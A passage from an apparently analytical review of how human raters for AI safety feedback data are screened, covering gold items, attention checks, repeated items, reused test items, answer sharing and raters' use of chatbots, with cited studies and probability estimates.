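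The pilot study *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) came closer to measuring predictive validity. It gave people two quick tests with objective answers, based on brightness and pitch, before asking them to label emotion in videos of shooter games. The tests predicted with 80% accuracy who would be a reliable annotator. This is encouraging for simple tests, but reliability here means consistency, and an annotator can consistently mislabel emotions.

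*Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) describes a method that selects workers based on their records on other subjects and how much they are likely to learn in training. It picked more accurate workers than competing methods did, though its advantage shrank when the pool was large enough to contain many good workers. If performance on other subjects helps predict performance on a new one, raters must differ partly in something that carries over between subjects, which agrees with the cattle results.

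Most recent papers report only the pass rate. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, reports that 24 of 33 workers from an online platform passed a ten-item test on recognising risks in tutoring conversations. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), which studies images in which an AI model has confused two meanings of a word, reports that only 1,138 of the 5,297 people who finished a 21-item exam got 18 or more right, although the items had unambiguous answers. Most of them may have found the items hard anyway, or may not have been trying.

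Lack of effort was a problem for *Real-World Summarization* (2025). The researchers filtered participants in advance, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a deliberately simple and visible attention check, but only 24% passed. After spending almost £800, they concluded that online workers weren't suitable for judging long texts by partly subjective criteria.

### Accuracy, agreement and the missing safety experiment

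Morinaga and colleagues found that people who had passed a test were moderately more accurate on cattle images, measured against correct labels. Zhang and colleagues found a far larger gain in agreement on summaries among people who had passed a test. But raters can agree without being accurate, and the check against experts was too imprecise to show how much of the gain came from better answers.

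The summary raters' results also differ from OpenAI's, where the unscreened raters agreed slightly more than the screened ones. The most likely reason is that the pools of applicants differed. OpenAI's unscreened raters came from the same vendors as its screened ones and may have included few people who clicked without reading, whereas almost a third of the candidates for the summary work failed the instructed check. A test helps most when many applicants are careless, so a developer whose vendor has already removed such people should expect a smaller gain.

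Neither experiment asked raters to make a hard safety judgment, such as noticing that a friendly reply recommends a dangerous dose. Results on safety data show only that the choice of raters affects the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Screening for consistency can therefore change what a chatbot learns to treat as harmful. The new verdicts were not necessarily better, since consistent raters may share a blind spot and a rater may have good reason to waver over a difficult case.

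To fill this gap, a developer could hire candidates regardless of their scores on clear items, then score them on hard safety items checked by specialists. About 85 raters would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 between the two scores 80% of the time, provided each rater judged enough hard items to give a reliable score. The main expenses would be paying the specialists and keeping on the raters who had failed the clear items.

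## Annotation records: raters who pass clear checks and disagree on contested safety items

Until somebody runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is a project that publishes both its raters' scores on checks and how much they agreed on the real work. Such projects are uncommon. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed papers that use people to evaluate long AI-written texts and found that only 6% filtered their data with attention checks or similar steps. Two recent papers report both figures, one on hostile TikTok comments and one on the quality of chatbot answers.

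### Perfect check scores and split votes

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained software to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Six raters answered yes or no to whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes.

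In the main round, all six raters passed every instructed check the researchers had mixed in, so they were clearly reading the text. Each rater labelled about 1,100 comments in that round, with roughly three checks per 100, so each probably saw more than 30 checks.

They still disagreed often. Three raters labelled each of 950 comments in the main round, and the published agreement figures imply that they were unanimous on only about 70%. (One passage in the appendix gives 89% and 96% for the two labels, but these don't fit the paper's other statistics.) Most of the disagreement was about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43) rather than whether it referred to them (0.59).

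All six raters in the pilot labelled every comment, including one that says "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians". The AfD is a German party that campaigns against immigration. The raters all agreed that the comment referred to immigrants, but they split 4 to 2 on whether it was negative. A rater could reasonably read it as criticising only criminals or as linking Ukrainians with crime. The raters were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority cleared, but on only 30% of the 44 that the majority called anti-immigrant, which were the kind the project was trying to find.

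All six raters had perfect check scores in the main round (the ceiling effect again), so the scores can't explain any difference between them. One rater called 37% of comments anti-immigrant, compared with 16% or 17% for three others. That rater seems to have applied a stricter standard on particular topics, since careless clicking would have raised the figure on every topic. The rater's figure was 65% on comments about welfare and economic competition, compared with 18% to 33% for the others, but 6% on comments seeking support for the AfD, in line with the others' 2% to 8%.

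The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. Raters had to decide whether a comment portrayed immigrants in a derogatory way, and the instructions listed calls for stricter borders as one way of doing so. A rater who followed the list would flag a plain demand for border controls, while one who looked for an insult would not. An outside expert who labelled 120 of the comments looked for insults, and noted that some comments were restrictive but not clearly derogatory.

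The expert agreed with the raters on 96% of the comments on which they were unanimous, and with the majority on 72% of the comments that split them 2–1. In a 2–1 split, two of the three raters (67%) are in the majority, so the expert behaved much like one more rater on those comments. The expert's answers therefore don't show whether the split comments were hard or contested.

### Why an attentive rater lost the job

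Eight people had taken the 50-comment qualification test. One got two of the three instructed checks right, which was below the 80% pass mark. With only three checks, a rater must get all of them right to pass, so a careful person with a 95% chance of passing each check would fail about one time in seven.

Another person passed the checks, but the researchers excluded them because their average kappa with the other raters on the second question was only 0.13. Cohen's kappa, as in *D2VBench*, corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters each call a quarter of the comments negative, they would agree on 62.5% of comments by chance (6.25% both negative and 56.25% both not negative). A kappa of 0.13 would put their agreement 13% of the way from 62.5% to 100%, or at about 67%. The retained raters' average kappa on this question in the pilot was 0.49, which would be about 81% agreement in the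 same example.

A consistent rater can get a score of 0.13, even though it looks like near-random answering. If one rater calls 80% of comments negative, including all of the 25% that a colleague flags, the two agree on 45% of comments. Chance alone would give 35% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.15. The first rater hasn't missed anything the colleague found, but has a much broader idea of what counts as negative.

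The excluded rater may have held such a view, misunderstood the question or answered carelessly after reading the text. Hakimi and colleagues report only the kappa for the exclusion, and kappa can't distinguish these cases. Kappa is also imprecise on 50 comments. For a single pair of raters, a kappa of 0.13 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, although averaging over pairings with several other raters narrows it. Two of the retained raters had a kappa of only 0.22 with each other in the main round.

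### Checks made from spoiled answers

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used checks closer to the real work. They collected human ratings to compare with those of AI judges and test whether the AI models favour their own answers. Three members of a trained in-house team rated each of 5,364 answers on six qualities. The researchers made check items by pairing answers with the wrong prompt, reversing the word order in each sentence or deleting up to a third of the characters.

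Average accuracy on these checks was over 97% in the final dataset, partly because the researchers had already removed raters who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work. The table shows some of the figures for the ordinary answers.

| Quality | All three raters agreed | Krippendorff's alpha | Within the experts' range | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 84% | 0.56 |
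| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 92% | 0.37 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.12 |
| Average of all six | 81% | 0.28 | 91% | 0.33 |

Raters agreed more often about conciseness than about helpfulness, yet alpha was much lower for conciseness. This can happen when nearly every answer gets the same mark. If three raters each gave the top mark to a random 96% of answers without reading them, they would all agree about 88% of the time. Alpha discounts agreement expected by chance. But a low alpha doesn't prove that the raters were poor, because even good raters have few differences to detect when almost every answer is concise.

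The 91% figure needs similar caution. Three experts rated a sample of 210 answers, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues counted any rating between the experts' lowest and highest as correct. If the experts gave 3, 4 and 5, any of those ratings was correct, and a rater who always gave 5 would be correct whenever at least one expert gave 5. The correlations with the experts' ratings are a stricter test, though skewed ratings lower them too.

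The raters almost always recognised spoiled text, but they graded competent answers much less consistently. The researchers had left out potentially harmful and overly subjective prompts, so these disagreements were not about safety.

### Safety ratings between and within groups

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) analysed safety ratings from a much larger panel of 112 people, who each judged the same 350 conversations on sensitive topics with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. A rater was counted as judging a conversation unsafe if they found any of five problems in it, such as misinformation or unfair bias.

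The median rater's verdicts had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of the whole panel. When the researchers split the panel randomly in half, the two halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. The standard formula for the reliability of averages (Spearman–Brown) implies a correlation of only about 0.25 between two individual raters. Large panels therefore give stable averages even when their members disagree widely. Because mistakes and differences of opinion both tend to average out, a stable average can't be used to tell which of them caused the disagreement.

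Many projects collect three answers per item. The average rating from three randomly chosen panel members correlated at 0.72 with the full panel's average, so another three could easily have reached a different verdict on a borderline conversation.

The panel covered ten groups defined by race and gender. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same ratings that found significant differences between groups. For example, white men were more likely to call a conversation safe. If a team of white men wrote the answer key for a screening test based on these conversations, candidates from other groups might score lower even if they were just as careful.

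But you can infer little about an individual rater from their group. Movva and colleagues correlated each rater's verdicts with GPT-4's. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the panel and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the groups, so raters in the same group often differed as much as raters in general. These correlations measure agreement with GPT-4, not the spread of the safety ratings themselves. With about 11 people per group, the study also couldn't rule out meaningful differences between groups in that agreement.

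The newer TikTok study adds evidence about individuals but little about groups, because five of its six raters identified as White. A developer who hires one rater from each group would get only one of the many views within that group.

### What a gold answer means when people disagree

Whether a split vote contains an error depends on what the developer was asking the raters to do. A stored answer means something different under each of Coyne's three roles: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence and exercising authority. Evidence has two rows in the table because raters can give evidence about facts or about what the public thinks.

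| Raters' role | What the stored answer is | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers' decision | The rater hasn't applied the designers' standard |
| Giving evidence about a fact | A claim that someone can check | Either the rater or the stored answer is wrong |
| Giving evidence about public opinion | One opinion among several | The rater may hold a minority view that the data should include |
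| Deciding on the public's behalf | The designers' own vote | Nothing about whether the rater is fit to decide |

Under the extension model, designers can overrule a rater who disagrees with them, but they can't do this when raters supply evidence about a fact, because the designers may be wrong. Coyne argues, for example, that designers are no better than raters at judging whether advice on medication doses is accurate. The stored answer and most of the ratings for the paracetamol item should therefore come from a pharmacist.

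Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards. If the question about the joke is whether the public finds it demeaning, a 50–50 split may be the correct result, and the developer should record the percentage. A majority vote would reduce that percentage to a yes or no, and a high agreement score would be a warning that the raters were too alike. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or refuse to answer, he favours giving a representative group authority to decide.

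Coyne advises handling such questions separately, with different raters and checks for each. A screening test that adds up marks for doses, jokes and politics produces a total with no clear meaning. The raters' roles can overlap, though. If designers want the chatbot to follow community standards, raters extend the designers' judgment by reporting what the community thinks. Coyne finds a less coherent mixture in InstructGPT, whose raters had to agree with the researchers but also say which groups' sensitive speech they could identify.

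There is also a good argument for using the designers' answers on contested items. Coyne notes that the extension model leaves the company fully responsible for what its chatbot does. If raters decide what is harmful, the company can later blame them, even though it chose them and wrote their instructions.

### Do screening tests remove minority views?

If researchers set the stored answers, candidates whose views differ from the researchers' could fail. How often this happens depends mainly on how many contested items the test contains. The table compares two invented, equally careful candidates. Both match the stored answer on 98% of clear items. On contested items, the candidate with the majority view matches it 80% of the time and the one with the minority view 20% of the time. The pass mark is 17 out of 20.

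| Contested items out of 20 | Majority view: chance of passing | Minority view: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 98% | 47% |
| 8 | 90% | Under 1% |

Defenders of clear items can therefore reply that such tests remove very few people for their opinions. Someone who thinks the joke about party supporters is harmless will still recognise the threat with the knife. Even if two items are contested, few careful candidates who hold the minority view will fail, because the pass mark allows three mistakes. If four items are contested, more than half of them will fail.

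The reply depends on the items being clear to everyone, and a small research team may not notice when they aren't. If a fifth of the public would reject the usual answer to an item, four people chosen at random would still all give that answer 41% of the time, and four colleagues with similar backgrounds would probably do so more often. Many such items would therefore pass the unanimous vote that Li and colleagues required.

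Rules that remove raters for disagreeing with one another are riskier than clear test items. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) collected crowd workers' judgments of arguments and dropped workers who failed too many hidden test questions, had a low kappa with other workers or answered yes unusually often. The last rule removes people who click yes without reading, but it can also remove people with a generous standard. It might have removed the strictest rater of the TikTok comments, whose average kappa in the main round equalled that of another retained rater.

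Some developers avoid such rules. Coyne describes an early Anthropic project that chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It didn't filter them by agreement, though it banned a small number for very poor work. A milder option is to accept more than one answer. *ARBEE* (2018), a project on recognising emotion from body movements, used control clips with a range of acceptable ratings and failed only people whose ratings fell outside it. The range protects minority views only if the people who set it know about them.

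Comparing the opinions of people who failed a test with those of people who passed would give direct evidence. The TikTok study can't provide this evidence because Hakimi and colleagues did not consider political orientation when choosing raters, which they list as a limitation.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistently they judged harm. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore probably not remove one demographic or political group much more than another, though the analysis could have missed small effects.

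Removing inconsistent raters could still remove a point of view. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts more harmful than the less consistent half did, so the remaining panel would be stricter. Part of this link may come from the scale. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. If so, the filter would favour people who give extreme ratings, whether or not they think more carefully.

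### Asking the same question twice

Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing raters some items again to check whether they answer consistently. The developer needs no stored answer, so a rater who always calls a joke harmless and one who always calls it demeaning can both get full marks. This removes the main way a test penalises minority views.

Their cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of a rater's items. At least 20 other items separate the two showings, and the second comes in a different session if possible. For a project with five raters and 2,000 items each, 5% repetition adds 500 answers, or $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At a 5% rate, each rater must answer 300 to 400 items to reach that minimum, so the method is unsuitable for raters who do only a few dozen.

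A more thorough version also rewords some items without changing their meaning. In existing data, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across all such pairs, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues state that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, so repeats could reveal inconsistency that clear items don't.

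A rater who approves the double dose of paracetamol on Monday and again on Thursday still passes the check, as does one who misreads the instructions the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend other methods, such as interviews, to learn how raters understand the question.

The check can also be unfair to careful people who are torn. Suppose a rater would call a joke harmless 70% of the time. They would give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, not much more often than someone tossing a coin. On 15 such items with a pass mark of 12 matches, the rater would pass about 7% of the time. To find careless raters, a developer would do better to repeat clear items, or to compare each rater with others who saw the same repeats.

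Any cutoff will keep some noise or discard some valid answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves the finished reward model. The check works only if raters don't notice the repeated items, since someone who remembers an earlier answer can give it again.

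## Evidence on whether raters recognise test items

Gold items, like repeated items, can fail when raters notice them. Raters can recognise a test in three ways, and each distorts the score differently.

### Three meanings of recognition

Raters taking a qualification test know they are being tested, so their scores show how well they judge items at their best, which may be better than how they judge them weeks into a contract. During paid work, knowing about the testing is mostly helpful, because raters who know that some items are gold, but not which ones, have a reason to take care over all of them.

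A rater can also recognise individual gold items among the ordinary ones. They can then take care over the gold items and rush the rest, which raises their score without improving their ordinary work.

A rater can also know an item's answer already, from seeing the item before or hearing about it from someone else. The score then partly measures memory, and it can be high even if the rater would have misjudged the item on a first reading.

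The table shows how accuracy would change for the half-effort rater from the earlier effort model if they spotted a gold item or already knew its answer.

| Gold item | Rater notices nothing | Rater spots it and takes full care | Rater already knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| Hard | 57.5% | 65% | 100% |
| Dosing error | 30% | 10% | 100% |

On clear items, recognising the test accounts for nearly all the inflation in raters' scores, because anyone who takes care gets these items right. A leaked answer adds only two points. On hard items, recognising the test helps raters much less, but a leaked answer makes the item useless for screening. The main risk for a developer who relies on clear items is therefore that they stand out, while the main risk with hard items is reuse. As before, extra care lowers accuracy on the dosing error.

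A rater can benefit from spotting only some of the gold items. With 20 hidden, clear-cut gold items and a pass mark of 17, the half-effort rater passes about 20% of the time if they spot none of them. If they spot half, they pass about 70% of the time, though their ordinary work is no better.

### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues tested whether gold items work better when they look like the other items. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online research platform, and asked each to choose the safer chatbot reply in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety comparisons. Two of the nine pairs were gold items.

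For 45 of the raters, the two gold items were unaltered pairs in which a reward model had scored one reply as almost certain to be the better one. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence that identified the item as an attention check and specified which reply to select. The researchers shuffled the nine pairs for each rater. Everyone received a base payment, and raters who got both gold items right received a bonus of half that amount. The researchers told all raters in the job description that the bonus depended on an attention check that "looks similar to the others".

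Appendix C.2 of the paper gives the raters' average accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

| Type of gold item | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking pairs separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than the instructed checks did, but the evidence for this difference is weak. There were only seven ordinary pairs, and the two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one answer per rater. A rater who is right 88% of the time will vary by about 12 points from one set of seven pairs to another. Even in the most favourable case, with half of each group passing, the standard error would be about 5 points for the difference between the gaps and nearly 4 points for each gap alone. The evidence that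 ordinary-looking gold items can separate raters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so better than instructed checks.

Two gold items are also a weak filter. A rater who guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time, and a careful rater with a 95% chance of getting each one right will miss at least one about 10% of the time. The raters who failed were still right on 81% or 83% of the ordinary pairs, far above the 50% expected from guessing, so most of them were probably trying.

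If the advantage is real, it may have a cause other than recognition. A rater who thought the job was to choose the more helpful reply would fail the unaltered pairs and pass the instructed checks without recognising any of them as test items.

The wording of the instructed checks could also have narrowed their gap. Liu and colleagues assigned the required answers at random, and in the printed version, one check requires raters to select the more harmful reply. The user in that item wants to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the required reply offers hurtful tactics. A rater who focused on safety and skimmed over the added instruction would fail the check but do well on the ordinary pairs.

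The experiment supports using gold items that resemble the work, but it didn't measure how many raters suspected an unaltered gold pair, or whether those who did treated it differently. The gaps also can't show whether hidden items made people work harder. To find that out, one would compare the average accuracy of all 45 raters in each group.

The seven ordinary pairs were fairly clear too, because Liu and colleagues kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore doesn't show how raters who pass clear gold items do on hard ones. A few of the recorded choices are still open to argument, so some of the "errors" may have been disagreements with the original labellers. In one pair, for example, a user wants to shame a political opponent in a debate, and both replies explain how.

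### Measuring recognition directly

No published study seems to have measured how often raters who give feedback for AI training recognise hidden gold items, though companies may hold such data privately. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of rating. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) retested 26 workers who were already under suspicion. Fifteen passed the usual gold items but failed an altered version, so a pass does not necessarily reflect judgment.

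The researchers could easily have measured recognition directly by asking each rater, after the last of the nine pairs, to name the two they thought were tests. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 36 chance of naming both correctly, so among 45 raters, one or two would do so by luck. If 15 did, the gold items would clearly stand out. The question has to come at the end, because asking it earlier would set raters looking for tests.

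A rater who can identify the gold items doesn't necessarily treat them differently. To test whether raters do, a developer could compare their accuracy on gold items with their accuracy on ordinary items of the same difficulty, whose answers specialists had checked. Much higher accuracy on the gold items would show that gold-item scores overstated the quality of the raters' work. The existing experiment can't provide this comparison because its gold pairs were chosen to have more certain answers than its ordinary ones.

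### How reused items become familiar

Verified items cost money, so developers have a strong incentive to reuse them. An ordinary item usually reaches each rater only once, so an item that a rater remembers is likely to be gold, whatever it looks like.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs a day, five of them gold, and a program picks each gold item at random from a pool of *G*. After the rater has seen *k* gold items, the chance that the next one is a repeat is

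1 − (1 − 1/*G*)ᵏ

The table gives results for three pool sizes. The typical contract Lambert describes lasts six weeks, or 30 working days.

| Gold items in the pool | Chance of a repeat on the first day | Chance that a gold item is a repeat after 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

With a pool of 20 gold items, nearly every gold item a rater sees after two weeks is a repeat. With 200, more than half are repeats by the end of the contract. The developer could keep a record and never show a rater the same item twice, but each rater would then need 150 different gold items over the six weeks.

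Repeats can build up quickly in practice. For *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), workers on Mechanical Turk checked the references given for facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each task contained six references, two of them gold. The researchers set aside 45 gold references per language, which they calculated would give workers a 90% chance of never seeing the same "golden set" twice.

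If a set means the two gold references in one task, and these are selected at random, a worker has about a 90% chance of not seeing the same set twice in about 15 tasks. But a worker can recognise one reference without having seen the same pair before. With random selection, someone who did six tasks in one language had about a 77% chance of seeing at least one gold reference again. Most annotations came from workers who did six tasks or fewer, but the ten busiest did between 59 and 272 each. Anyone who did 59 tasks of the same kind in one language would have seen each gold reference an average of 2.6 times.

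Raters who see an item again can infer that it is probably a test, but not what the correct answer is. If the developer gives feedback, as with announced gold items, they may also remember the answer.

Hettiachchi and colleagues report in their survey of crowdsourcing that workers can also identify gold items collectively, and pay them more attention, when a large batch contains only a few. For similar reasons, Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, though their own experiment used two.

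A developer can enlarge the pool by having a program create gold items, for instance by changing one date in a correct reply. Hettiachchi and colleagues, in their paper on visible gold, cite evidence that such programs can supply more gold items without raising costs. But raters who have seen a dozen replies with an altered date may start to recognise the type, even if each item is new to them. Another option is to repeat some ordinary items as well as gold ones, so that a repeat no longer shows that an item is gold. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating ordinary items to measure consistency.

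### Shared answers

Shared answers are most damaging to a fixed qualification test, because one person who has passed it can help many others. On a ten-item test with two options per item and a pass mark of nine, someone who has all ten answers is certain to pass. If the developer instead draws each candidate's ten items at random from a bank of 100, a list of ten answers from the bank will cover one of the candidate's items on average. A candidate who uses the list and guesses the rest will pass about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for someone who only guesses.

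The larger bank costs ten times as much to write and check. Tests drawn from it also vary slightly in difficulty, so a developer who uses it needs to know how hard each item is.

Raters can share answers during paid work too. The survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues lists collusion between workers as a threat to data quality and describes statistical methods for finding groups whose answers are suspiciously similar. Clear items are of little use for detecting collusion because honest, careful raters also give nearly identical answers to them.

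Copying is easier to detect on hard items, because people who work separately tend to make different mistakes. If two raters each get 65% of 20 hard items right and their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only two or three items, whereas two raters who copied the same list with seven wrong answers will share all seven. Shared mistakes are still not proof of copying, because an item like the paracetamol reply leads many honest people to the same wrong answer.

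### Harmful items in mostly harmless work

Gold items can also stand out by their subject. If a rater spends the day comparing recipes and holiday plans, a message threatening somebody with a knife may look like a test. The 90-rater experiment didn't test this, because nearly all of its prompts, both gold and ordinary, concerned wrongdoing or harm. What follows is therefore based on reasoning about probabilities rather than on experimental evidence.

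Let *g* be the share of all items that are gold, and suppose that every gold item contains an obvious threat. Let *h* be the share of ordinary items that also contain one. When a rater meets an obvious threat, the chance that it is a gold item is

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*h*)

The table uses a gold share of 5%.

| Ordinary items with an obvious threat | Chance that an obvious threat is gold |
|---|---|
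| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

A rater who assumed that every obvious threat was a test would be wrong more often than right only if such threats made up more than 5% of the ordinary work. They are probably rarer than that in many feedback projects. InstructGPT's raters marked only 6.9% of training prompts as sensitive, and that label also covered merely political text.

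To hide the gold items completely, the developer would have to make threats as common among gold items as among ordinary ones. If 1% of ordinary items contain a threat, only one gold item in a hundred should contain one. The rest could be harmless pairs like the one about the boiled egg. But a rater who sees 150 gold items in six weeks would then see only one or two threats, far too few to measure how well the rater catches them.

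A developer could avoid this problem by sending all the harmful material to a smaller team. PLLuM did so for other reasons, and gold threats would not stand out in such a queue. But that team would have to read much more distressing text. Its members would also expect to find harm, so their scores might not measure how well someone would notice a single real threat in a week of harmless text.

Whether raters guess that a threat is a test matters less if they would take a real threat just as seriously. Most people who notice the message about the knife will mark it as harmful whether or not they suspect a test. Their scores would then be a reasonable guide to how they handle obvious threats, but not to how carefully they rate items that don't look like tests.

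### Raters who use language models

A rater can also pass a gold item without recognising it, by asking a chatbot. Clear items offer little protection against this, because if a reward model predicts with near certainty which reply people prefer, another AI model can probably choose the same one. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, note that language models can answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people can. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, concludes that AI agents working on their own can pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

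Estimates of how often raters use AI to answer depend greatly on what researchers count. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed this use most directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their Prolific records by time. ChatGPT supplied or contributed to answers in 1% of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over the period.

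About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once. That figure is less reliable than the 1%, because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions and an AI model classified them. If the model wrongly flagged just one submission in 2,000, a worker with 1,750 would more likely than not be counted by mistake. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. An indirect method that concealed each person's answer gave 14%, which was not significantly different.

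The 21 heaviest users of the assistance, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.4%. A small team of raters might therefore include no heavy user, or one who produces a large share of its data.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, which raters also give when they compare replies. Prolific's optional detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, and they paid for all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI.

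The 1% covers all kinds of studies, so the rate for chatbot feedback could be higher or lower. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance more often in longer and better-paid tasks, and much feedback work may be both. They had no records from other AI services, which three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month.

Other studies have reported much higher figures. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. This is a share of people, not answers, so it doesn't contradict the 1%. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions in its research team's studies showed clear signs of language model use, mostly in open-ended answers.

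AI use varies greatly by platform. In a mid-2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases. They found no sign of AI use in a group of 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it. Such requests don't always work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* cites another task in which up to 24% of workers used a model after being asked not to.

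Studies disagree about how common fully automated respondents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found that they made up 11–16% of the Mechanical Turk samples and at most 1% of those from any other platform. Even the ones it detected resembled scripted bots more than language models. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, and quotes a critic's objection that outside researchers can't check the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and 6–41% of participants failed them. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the higher rates, though people who took the survey at home may have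 been more distracted.

The harm to a developer from raters using chatbots depends on what the ratings are for. A chatbot might notice the double dose of paracetamol that most raters miss, which would make the rater more accurate. On the joke about party supporters, the same rater would be passing off the chatbot's opinion as a person's, and the developer would be training a new model on an older model's preferences.

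## Experiments: testing once, testing regularly and announcing the test

A qualification test shows how well a rater judges on one day, but the contract may then run for six weeks. Most research on whether raters keep up that early quality has been done with people who label photographs, and the results conflict.

### Qualifying once

In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to click on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of an object in a photo, such as a dog, and turned the four clicks into a box around the object. The qualification test had five photos, and all 20 clicks had to land within about ten pixels of a correct point. Candidates who failed saw where their clicks should have gone and could try again as often as they liked. Those who passed never had to retake the test, because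 the researchers expected them to keep up that standard.

Unlimited retakes make a strict test much more lenient. A candidate who places 90% of clicks correctly has about a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right, but a 73% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The test also drew on a small pool of photos, so candidates who retake it may see the same photo again and remember where to click.

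The researchers kept checking raters after admitting them. Each batch of ten photos contained a hidden gold item, and a rater who misplaced a click on it couldn't submit the batch. The candidate in the example would have been stuck on about a third of batches.

In a trial by Papadopoulos and colleagues on 200 photos, raters' boxes overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 75.4% with no safeguards, 85.7% with the qualification test, and 87.1% with both the test and the hidden gold items. The test alone brought raters close to the 88% overlap between two sets of boxes based on experts' work. But 200 photos make only 20 batches, too few to show what happens over weeks of work. The ten-point gain with the test could have come from the feedback, careless candidates giving up, or both.

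### Steady accuracy over months

The assumption that quality lasts came from an earlier study of Mechanical Turk workers, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017). It analysed three to nine months of work by people who described pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions and from 88.1% to 89.0% on checking.

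These figures leave out everyone who stopped before 100 tasks. They also count a description as accurate if other workers judged it true, even if it was lazy. About 7% of the people describing pictures came to rely on phrases that would fit almost any image. A chatbot rater who always picked the longer reply could look just as steady.

The study also measured predictive validity, which is missing from the developers' records. Among question writers who completed at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points. But each task required about 14 questions with answers, so the prediction was based on about 70 pieces of ordinary work. A test of 70 clear-cut items might not predict later accuracy as well.

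Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were consistent by habit or were doing just enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a pass mark of either 96% or 70%, and showed only some of them their current score. Workers judged whether a short description matched part of a picture. Each task included three hidden gold items, such as the description "a very tall sailboat" for a woman in a white dress, and the score covered the last 30 gold items.

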